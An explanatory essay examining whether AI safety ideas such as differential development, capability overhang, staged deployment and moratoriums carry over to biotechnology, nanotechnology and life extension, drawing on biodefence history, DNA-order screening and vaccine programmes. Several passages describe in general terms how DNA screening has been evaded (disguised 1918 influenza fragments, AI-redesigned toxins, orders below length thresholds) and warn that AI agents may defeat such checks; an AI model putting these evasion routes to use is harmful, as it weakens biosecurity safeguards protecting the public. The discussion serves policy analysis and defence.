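# Which AI safety concepts carry over to biotechnology, nanotechnology and life extension, and what the record says about them

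## What are the concepts, and what would count as a successful transfer?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or because people lose control of it. Much of its policy work is based on five ideas about timing: differential development, capability overhang, dual-use evaluation, staged deployment and the moratorium. Biologists, nanotechnologists and, to a lesser extent, researchers on ageing have argued over versions of these ideas for decades and sometimes acted on them, so there is a record to consult.

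### Five concepts

**Differential development** means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that increase it, so that protection arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, list three kinds of technology worth speeding up: defensive ones, such as a vaccine; safety technologies, which make another technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant; and substitutes, such as a solar farm that replaces the coal plant. The order in which technologies arrive can by itself matter a great deal. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics. In Project Glasswing, an example from AI, the company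 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could repair their own software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws after two months.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of the American missile shield proposed in the 1980s. A country that no longer fears retaliation has less reason not to strike first, so a shield can make an attack more likely even though it looks purely defensive. Nielsen also found that some well-informed people thought brain-computer interfaces were "obviously" defensive, while others thought they were obviously offensive.

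A **capability overhang** is a stock of unused inputs or designs that lets capability jump once the missing piece arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the version in computing, where enough hardware already exists to run many powerful systems when the software is first written, so many will be running almost as soon as the first. A pause in AI development could build up the same kind of stock. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) keeps doubling every six months while capability stands still. Research capacity in the model grows with the square root of compute, so after two years developers would have sixteen times the compute and four times the research capacity, but no better models.

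Whether the jump itself is dangerous depends on how danger varies with speed, an assumption that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes explicit. If the monthly danger of training ever stronger models rises in proportion to the pace, covering a given stretch of capability quickly carries no more of that danger than covering it slowly, because the higher monthly risk lasts for fewer months. If the monthly danger rises faster than the pace, moving quickly carries more total danger.

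AI companies also use the phrase for slow adoption, which doesn't imply a sudden jump. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and reports that heavy ChatGPT users draw on seven times as much of the models' reasoning as typical users.

**Dual-use evaluation** means judging whether the results of a piece of work could do serious harm as well as good, before starting the work or releasing the results. For example, OpenAI tested whether its model GPT-5.6 Sol could attack the Chromium and Firefox browsers. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself, which left it below the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold. OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might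 use a model or combine it with other tools.

**Staged deployment** means releasing a technology to successively larger groups or areas and deciding at each step whether to continue. That decision is real only if what happens at one step can delay or stop the next. Anthropic widened access to its Mythos-class models in stages, from the first 50 partners in April 2026 to about 150 more on 2 June. It wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that a version with added safeguards had been released to the public. To judge whether the public release depended on such a decision, an observer would need to know what changed between the two dates.

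Stages can also become permanent tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later product page, describes one underlying model under two names, with fewer restrictions for vetted organisations than for everyone else.

A **moratorium** is an agreed or ordered pause on a defined kind of research or use. Unlike a ban, it is expected to end. Under Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would stop frontier AI development in 2035, with AI at about the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

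The five concepts interact. In particular, a moratorium can let an overhang build up, which makes the moratorium harder to sustain. In Gan's worked example, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of a pause, but only 5.74 months two years in, because compute has accumulated. The other side therefore has less and less time to respond. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, but in Gan's example an agreement is worth keeping for both countries only until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of real countries, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the dates.

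### Three technologies

Biotechnology uses living things, or molecules taken from them, to make products and to change organisms. Researchers can read a genome cheaply, order stretches of DNA from commercial suppliers, and edit genes with CRISPR, a bacterial defence system repurposed to cut DNA at a chosen place. Regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, for inherited blood disorders, in 2023. Researchers also assembled infectious poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002 and ran a bacterial cell on a chemically made genome in 2010, and they now use software to design proteins that no organism makes. The special worry is that organisms copy themselves, so a pathogen can multiply as it spreads, unlike a chemical spill, which gets thinner.

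"Nanotechnology" refers to two very different things. *Nanomaterials* are materials with structure below about 100 nanometres (a human hair is very roughly 80,000 nanometres thick). They are already in products on sale, such as zinc oxide particles in sunscreen, silver particles in odour-resistant clothing and carbon nanotubes in batteries. Their risks are mostly questions for toxicologists, such as what the particles do in a lung or a river. *Molecular manufacturing* is the proposed use of molecular machines to build products with atomic precision, and the fears about it concern cheap new weapons and machines that copy themselves in the wild. Nobody has built the general-purpose factory that the proposal describes, although researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope and fold DNA into chosen shapes, and every living cell contains molecular machinery that assembles proteins.

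The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that labels such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence each cover activities with very different risks, so rules aimed at the label catch too much or too little. Evidence about one activity may also be a poor guide to another with the same label. If a safety rule worked for nanoparticle sunscreen, that would be almost no evidence about how to handle self-copying machines.

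Life extension covers medical attempts to slow, stop or reverse ageing itself. The rationale is that cancer, heart disease and dementia share underlying causes, such as DNA damage and the build-up of worn-out cells that no longer divide, so treating those causes might delay all three. Several candidates have reached human trials. Rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take to prevent rejection, lengthens the lives of mice, and researchers have tested low doses in healthy older people. Senolytics are drugs meant to clear out the worn-out cells. Metformin, an old diabetes drug, has had small trials on signs of ageing, and its supporters have long wanted a large one. These trials mostly measure stand-ins for lifespan, such as blood markers, immune response or physical function, because measuring lifespan itself would take decades.

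### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a problem that underlies all five concepts. Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily but do not know what harm it will do. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design or use of cars, but it had no way to foresee the smog. By the time the smog was obvious, industries and millions of drivers depended on the car as it was.

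The dilemma is only a tendency. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that knowledge of a danger and control over it vary separately from case to case. A technology can be new while its danger is familiar, as when a new engine emits a pollutant that chemists have understood for years. In civil aviation and nuclear power, nobody can calculate every path to disaster, but a fairly small number of competent operators can build in many layers of precaution. Risky scientific research is a more extreme case. Knowledge is poorest there because the experiment is meant to do something for the first time, yet control can be strong because funders can refuse money and the researchers mostly know one another.

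Each concept addresses a different part of this problem. Dual-use evaluation tries to produce the knowledge earlier. Staged deployment produces it through small exposures, while the developer can still withdraw the product. A moratorium extends the period in which the technology is easy to steer, which helps only if somebody uses the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that "a pause that teaches nothing only adds exposure" in the case where compute does not grow.

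Differential development requires more. Sandbrink and colleagues note that its users must be able both to foresee what technologies will do and to influence when they arrive. They find that people can sometimes do both, though Collingridge thought the two abilities seldom come together. An earlier version of their paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its effects are known. The concept of a capability overhang, by contrast, identifies a problem without offering a remedy. Finding an overhang gives people reason to think they will have only a short period in which they both understand a technology and can still steer it.

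Collingridge also proposed remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the arguments around it, so the test for a successful transfer should require more than citations.

### Three tests of transfer

The weakest claim is that a concept *described* a field, meaning that people working there used it to make sense of their own situation. Papers, committee reports, laws or minutes of meetings from the time settle this if they contain the idea under any name, since a biologist may have practised staged deployment without ever hearing the term. A label that a historian attaches forty years later shows that the concept fits the case, but not that it guided anyone.

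A stronger claim is that the concept *changed a decision*. This means that somebody with authority did something they would otherwise not have done, and the record connects the act to the idea. Examples would be a funder's refusal with stated reasons, a condition written into a permit, or a postponed release. The connection is often less clear. OpenAI said it first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because its tests could not rule out every misuse and because the US government had asked for a limited start. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributes the postponement to the government's concerns about cybersecurity. The release was certainly staged, but outsiders cannot tell how much the company's own evaluation contributed, because they do not have the correspondence.

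For safety, the most important claim is that the concept *changed an outcome*, so that less harm happened than would have happened without it (or more, since a precaution can backfire). A concept can be widely used and still fail this test. Environmental impact assessment, the practice of studying a project's effects before approving it, is familiar to planners and written into law in many countries. Yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* judges that such assessments have rarely informed society's decisions in advance as their designers hoped, and that many have become a mere procedure. If a road builder commissions the study, files it, and then builds the road as planned, the concept has helped describe the situation but has not reduced pollution in the river beside the road.

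Evidence about outcomes has to include a plausible account of what would have happened without the safety measure, because harm can be absent for other reasons. Sandberg lists a 1977 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification among the more successful restrictions on technology, and no army has a useful weather weapon today. But the cloud seeding that the United States tried in the Vietnam War was already unreliable, so the treaty may have banned something that did not work. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg argues that the bans succeeded because hardly anyone wanted it. In both cases, the harm might well not have occurred even without a ban.

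Some kinds of evidence are stronger. A country that adopted a rule can be compared with a similar one that did not. Harm may fall soon after a change and in the places where the change applied, or inspectors may catch a specific failure before it causes an accident. For rare catastrophes, there may be no such evidence. Before new particle colliders started up at Brookhaven, near New York, and at CERN, near Geneva, a few physicists thought the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts studied the question, the machines ran, and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that this may have been responsible risk assessment, or that the assessment may have been a ritual and everybody was lucky.

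## Did the concepts travel from AI to the older fields, or the other way?

Writers on AI took most of the five concepts from people who worried about nanotechnology, biology or computer security. The older fields have borrowed little from AI, and only recently.

### The nanotechnology background of differential development

In April 2001, Nick Bostrom presented an early version of the paper that named differential development at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that promotes molecular manufacturing and tries to prepare for it. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), lists ways humanity could suddenly die out, ranked roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first, badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals that lead it to destroy them) is fourth, and an engineered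 pathogen is fifth.

The case for differential development starts from the weakness of bans. Bostrom thinks it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent states, surveillance is limited, and inspectors have little to look for when a technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single release of a machine that copies itself in the wild could kill everyone.

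On this view, people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build the weapons, because a secret that many share is extremely hard to contain. He expected a destructive self-copying machine to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so without deliberate effort the weapon would come first. For biotechnology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them.

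Work that helps attack and defence equally counts as neutral in this scheme, unless a country "we identify as responsible" does it. Bostrom then counts it as an advantage, because it adds to that country's lead over potential enemies. This exception could undo much of the rule, because two rivals who each consider themselves responsible would both conclude that they should hurry.

Bostrom also argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence whatever the order, and that once it exists it could help with other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology so much that adequate defences would soon follow the first dangerous machines. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology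 would make uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, much easier, and some people would prefer to reach superintelligence that way.

I don't think the argument works as it stands, and its first premise is the weak point.

The premise treats the danger of superintelligence as fixed. If years of safety research can reduce that danger, early arrival has a drawback that the argument leaves out. The promised help with other dangers also depends on the system working for its makers, and the badly programmed version on Bostrom's own list would not. AI safety researchers now often use differential development to argue for nearly the opposite order, speeding up safeguards and slowing down the most capable AI. The order that the concept supports depends on people's estimates of each danger.

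In the same paper, Bostrom describes an early form of capability overhang. He imagines that designs for dangerous self-copying machines are already on the internet when a laboratory builds the first device able to make them.

### Biosafety levels as a model for AI companies

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely after" the four biosafety levels used in American laboratories. At biosafety level 1, for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, staff can work at an open bench. At biosafety level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, they work in sealed suits or use sealed cabinets. Anthropic's policy similarly required stricter precautions for models with more dangerous abilities.

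Anthropic has since moved away from the biological model. At first a level described both a model and its safeguards, but from October 2024 it described only the safeguards. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define each level's tests before building models that reached the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July keeps the levels as names for safeguards already in use. For future models, Anthropic considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

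Part of the trouble was measurement, because a biosafety officer usually knows which organism is in the freezer and what it has done to people before, whereas an AI developer has to work out what a new model can do. In its review of the first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

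The other problem was that Anthropic could bind only itself. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

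The safety levels borrowed from biology did change decisions. Anthropic says the third level, which it activated in May 2025, pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. But this is Anthropic's account of its own policy, and it doesn't show whether the safeguards prevented any attacks. Biology's contribution is also hard to isolate, because the change came from a rule that certain abilities require certain safeguards, and a company could have written that rule without knowing about biosafety levels.

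### Dual-use norms and the Asilomar name

AI researchers had looked to biology before, though less than one might expect. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some AI results before publishing them, and wrote that this was already the norm in biotechnology and computer security. They also cited biologists' debate over gain-of-function research, which can make organisms more dangerous to study a threat, as a model of healthy discussion about openness.

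Brundage and colleagues used computer security as their main model. From it they took red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its flaws, and the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. They also drew warnings from other dual-use technologies. Cryptography, like AI, consists of algorithms, runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses. Governments had struggled to control it through export rules, and Brundage and colleagues thought AI policy should avoid such rules or at least adopt them very cautiously.

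Their description of biology may have been too flattering. Bostrom had complained that Australian researchers quickly published their work on a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The researchers had made the virus by accident while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. Biologists may have become more careful in the following years, but one sentence calling prior assessment "the norm" does not show how many papers anyone assessed or whether anyone withheld a result.

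The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 have an even looser connection to biology. They are named after the Californian conference centre where AI researchers met that year, and where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The shared name does not show that the AI researchers copied any of the biologists' rules.

### Borrowing between nanotechnology and biology

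Nanotechnologists had used the same biological precedent. The Foresight Institute drafted its safety guidelines during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. In a later draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), Jacobstein presented the recombinant DNA rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as a "successful precedent" for self-regulation. He conceded that molecular machines would differ from living systems about as much as a Boeing 747 differs from a sparrow. He drew only the lesson that scientists can prepare in advance and that their preparations can work.

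Jacobstein's evidence was that privately funded researchers kept voluntarily submitting their plans for review. This is good evidence that people accepted the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules prevented accidents, since the early experiments might have been harmless anyway. Bostrom in turn cited a 2000 version of the Foresight guidelines for ways to make self-copying machines safer, such as designing them so that almost any mutation would stop them working.

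### From AI to biology since 2022

A few tools have recently moved from AI to biology, mostly where biologists build or use AI themselves. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many kinds of organism. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. Filtering training data is a familiar safety method for language models. But anyone can download Evo 2, so a determined user could try to train it further on the missing genomes.

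Also in 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. They worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing, and arranged for a biosecurity organisation to vet people who asked for the sensitive data. This put tiered access to biological information into practice. But the practice of fixing a flaw before announcing it comes from computer security, which Brundage and colleagues had also drawn on for AI. Biologists also had their own form of tiered access long before 2022, since scientists often have to apply to see individual patients' genetic data.

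An AI company restricting how biologists can use its product is different from biologists adopting a rule for their own laboratories. For example, the safeguards that Anthropic added to the public version of its Mythos-class model in 2026 block high-risk biology tasks.

### Why shared origins weaken the evidence

Agreement between fields is better evidence for a safety concept when each field discovered it separately than when one learned it from another. Suppose one field's endorsement triples the odds that a concept is sound. A second, independent endorsement of the same strength would triple them again, for a factor of nine, but if the second field simply copied the first, the factor would stay at three. Most real cases fall somewhere between, because people usually give a concept some thought before borrowing it.

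Several people in this history worked together or attended the same workshops. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose writing made molecular manufacturing famous, attended the 1999 Monterey workshop, and Bostrom cited his work in 2002. Drexler later joined the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, and took part in the 2017 workshop behind the report by Brundage and colleagues. Dario Amodei, who went on to lead Anthropic, also took part in that workshop. Anders Sandberg, who has written about differential development both alone and with Sandbrink and colleagues, worked at Bostrom's institute as well. Attending the same workshop does not prove that one person persuaded another, but it would be a mistake to treat these people's views as independent.

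Shared origins do not weaken evidence about outcomes in the same way. If containment stops a laboratory infection, it doesn't matter who invented the rules. Trying a borrowed idea in a new field can also produce new evidence. For example, Anthropic's difficulty with levels defined in advance is evidence about AI that could not have come from a biology laboratory.

Some of the concepts have independent roots. Doctors and drug regulators developed trial phases to protect patients, without any help from AI or nanotechnology. Software companies separately learned to release an update to a small share of users first, because a bug that reaches everybody is expensive. Two groups with different problems both arrived at staged deployment, which supports it better than a chain of citations would. That support applies only to situations like theirs, where a small early group can reveal a harm while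 there is still time to stop.

Moratoriums also have more than one source. The nuclear powers of the day paused weapons tests in 1958, well before biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Dual-use evaluation has a partly separate source in computer security, where researchers delay publishing a flaw to give the software maker time to repair it. A recipe for a dangerous virus may have no equivalent repair, so the success of delayed disclosure in software is weak evidence for how long a biologist should wait.

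Differential development has the weakest claim to independent discovery. People built defences long before 2002, but the general rule about which technologies to develop first comes largely from Bostrom and a small circle of colleagues and readers, so their agreement should count for little more than one endorsement. Better support would be cases where someone deliberately developed protective technology first and less harm followed.

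## Has putting defensive technology first worked in biotechnology?

Governments have spent heavily on biological defences since 2001, so biotechnology is an obvious place to check whether building protection first reduces harm. Some of those defences saved lives in natural outbreaks. There is much less evidence that they prevented biological attacks, and a worker at one defence laboratory may have carried out an attack.

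### Protection in biology

Sandbrink and colleagues list three kinds of protective technology (defensive, safety and substitute), and biology has examples of each. Masks and vaccines are defensive. As a safety technology, engineers can give a modified bacterium an altered genetic code so that it cannot easily exchange working genes with wild microbes. Some researchers want to vaccinate wild animals with a live virus that spreads between them, and Sandberg suggests a substitute, a vaccine delivered without a virus, that could do the same job more safely.

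The journal version of the paper, by Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, keeps this scheme but gives the approach a new name.

### When the strategy should work

Deciding which technologies to speed up requires judging what they will do. Sandberg thinks this is easiest when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew how much more energy nuclear reactions release than chemical ones, so they could foresee the bomb's destructiveness before anyone built it. Judging is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because people can see the early harms. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many effects, some good and some bad.

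Speeding up the protection must also be possible. Funding helps most in neglected fields and in fields where researchers can improve something that already works. Sandberg's example is solar panels, whose price fell by about 20% each time total shipments doubled, so early buyers made them cheaper for later ones. The protection also has to act directly on the hazard, spread widely and be reasonably safe itself.

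A single careless group can release a dangerous organism even if every other group refuses to. Acting alone can also help protection, because one funder can pay for a vaccine that every other funder has turned down.

An earlier defence reduces risk by shortening the period without protection. Suppose a new threat carries a 2% chance of disaster each year until a defence exists. If the defence arrives ten years after the threat, the chance of avoiding disaster until then is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% risk. If extra research brings the defence forward by four years, the risk falls to about 11%.

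But the same research may also teach people how to build the threat. If it brings the threat forward by four years too, the gap is ten years again. If it brings the threat forward by only one year, the gap is seven years and the risk is about 13%. The benefit depends on how much more the research speeds up the defence than the threat. Vaccines against existing diseases are therefore an easier case than defences against weapons nobody has built, because research cannot make an existing disease arrive sooner.

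The calculation also assumes that the defence ends the danger. If it only halves the yearly risk, the total risk over the same ten years is about 15% instead of 11%.

### American biodefence after 2001

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence had been well under $1 billion a year. It totalled more than $60 billion over the next decade, although much of that money also served ordinary public health.

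Project BioShield, which Congress approved in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Such products have almost no private customers, so the government promised to buy them. The first large contract offered VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, but most of the money depended on delivery. VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable, missed a deadline for starting a human trial, and lost the contract in December 2006. That month, Congress created an agency, BARDA, to help pay for the expensive development work before delivery.

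Government support for the smallpox vaccine now sold as Jynneos turned out better. The vaccine is safer than older ones for people with weak immune systems, and it also works against mpox, a related disease. Smallpox has not returned, but when mpox spread internationally in 2022, American studies found that two doses prevented roughly 66% to 89% of cases. But the national stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses when the outbreak began, because the government had let millions of earlier doses expire. Tecovirimat, a smallpox drug from the same stockpile, did not speed up recovery from mpox in two randomised trials.

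In 2019 an index from Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, but the country then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich nations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) still calls American biosecurity governance "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats". Buying medicines did not ensure that health services could detect an outbreak early or get the medicines to people in time.

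### Checks on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have worked for about twenty years to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong customers. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), from the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, describes the process. A researcher sends a sequence to a supplier, and the supplier or a contractor checks both the sequence and the customer. The supplier then makes the DNA or refuses the order, and may alert the authorities if it refuses. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent standards consistently call for suppliers to verify every customer's identity and for anyone ordering a sequence of concern to also show a legitimate use for it.

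In 2006, a newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* lists this purchase among the events that prompted leading suppliers to promote common rules through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The US government added voluntary guidance in 2010.

*Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, an association of engineering biologists, relays the consortium's estimate that its members have about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity. The share of suppliers that screen could be lower, because many small companies could share the remaining capacity, and a buyer who wants to avoid screening needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that about 80% of *suppliers*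 would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. It argues that full coverage is unnecessary if attackers cannot tell which suppliers don't screen.

Screening systems can also miss dangerous orders. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. No piece could cause an infection by itself, but 36 of the suppliers shipped them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that redesigned toxins also often passed the screening software.

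Part of the problem is commercial. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that screening costs money and can delay orders, so a supplier that screens may lose customers to one that doesn't. Buyers and regulators have also had no agreed way to verify that a supplier screens.

The United States has tried to solve this through research grants. A 2024 framework required recipients of federal life-science money to buy only from suppliers that screened, but CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that it relied mainly on the suppliers' own word. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and the White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms:

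- Suppliers to federally funded researchers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
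- Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

NIST will also run test attacks on screeners and suppliers, which addresses the weakness the MIT team found. The rules don't take full effect until October 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they work.

Privately funded laboratories and companies fall outside the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried that a determined buyer could stay below the length threshold, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter organisms in many ways without making DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress, but was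 unsure whether NIST would get the money to do the work.

NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing a letter supporting mandatory screening.

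Screening may also become less effective over time. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write for Sentinel Bio, a funder that wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. They warn that checking gene-length orders is not enough by itself, because researchers can now assemble genomes from shorter pieces, and that AI agents may defeat many current checks unless suppliers update them. They would give screening a lower priority if circumstances changed enough. The worked example assumes that a defence is permanent once it arrives, but screening needs constant updating.

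### Vaccines, genetic brakes and clean air

Fast-vaccine programmes have the strongest record. In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop mRNA medicines. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for a piece of a pathogen, so developers can adapt it to a new disease by changing the instructions while keeping most of the manufacturing process. In 2017 governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) with $460 million to develop vaccines ahead of outbreaks.

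Such groundwork helped developers deliver COVID-19 vaccines within a year. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in its first year. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that it prevented only about 2.5 million through 2024, still a very large benefit.

This success did not secure the funding. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that the vaccines did not protect well enough against upper airway infections. Many vaccine researchers objected that protection against severe illness matters more, and that speed is most valuable at the start of a pandemic. The department had already cancelled more than $700 million of support for Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccines. That December, CEPI offered up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of one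 of them. One willing funder was enough to keep the vaccine in development, which fits Sandberg's argument, but with far less money.

DARPA's Safe Genes programme is a purer example of building protection first. It began in 2017 with $65 million for seven research teams, partly in response to gene drives. These are genetic changes that spread through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit them. According to Sandberg, the programme aimed to make gene editing controllable and reversible, and to find ways to clean up after an accidental release. The teams developed proteins and small molecules that switch off CRISPR, and worked on gene drives that would die out after some generations. Nobody released a gene drive into the wild during the programme, so these safeguards have worked in laboratories but have not been tested in a real accident.

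Disinfecting indoor air has a longer history. Ultraviolet lamps near a ceiling can kill germs as the air circulates. At a hospital in Lima, researchers sent air from a ward with tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals breathing untreated air became infected, compared with about 10% when the lamps were on. Results outside hospitals are less consistent. During a measles epidemic in 1941, far fewer susceptible children fell ill in Philadelphia-area classrooms with lamps, but later school trials found little benefit, possibly because children also infected one another on buses and at home. A 2025 trial in Australian care homes found no clear reduction in infections on its main measure.

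Air disinfection nevertheless meets Sandberg's conditions unusually well. The lamps act directly on airborne germs, nobody has to identify the pathogen first, and an attacker would learn very little from research on the lamps. They protect people only in the rooms that have them, so the main obstacle is paying to install them in enough rooms.

### When defensive work creates the hazard

In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the 2001 anthrax letters alone. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland and had worked on anthrax vaccines. If the FBI was right, a biodefence researcher carried out the attack that prompted the field's great expansion. No court tested the case, because Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors filed charges. A National Research Council panel also found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where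 the spores came from.

The expansion gave more people access to dangerous organisms. The United States built many new high-containment laboratories, and Congress's auditors warned in 2009 that no federal agency was responsible for tracking their number or their combined risk.

Supporters of the research can reply that developers often need a pathogen to test a vaccine against it, and that natural epidemics have killed far more people than laboratory insiders have. These are good arguments for having some laboratories, but they don't justify an unlimited number. The objection to the research is much weaker for defences that require no stock of live pathogens, such as masks, air disinfection and checks on DNA orders. Funders can put those first and restrict the riskier work to a few well-supervised places.

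Self-spreading vaccines raise a harder problem, because the protection itself is hazardous. In a trial on a Spanish island about 25 years ago, researchers vaccinated roughly half of a group of captured rabbits with a virus designed to spread. About a month later, more than half of the unvaccinated rabbits had antibodies too. Advocates hope that similar vaccines could stop diseases such as Lassa fever in wild animals before people catch them. Critics, including Sandbrink and Esvelt, worry that a spreading virus could evolve after release, when nobody could recall it, and that the skills needed to make one might help someone build a weapon.

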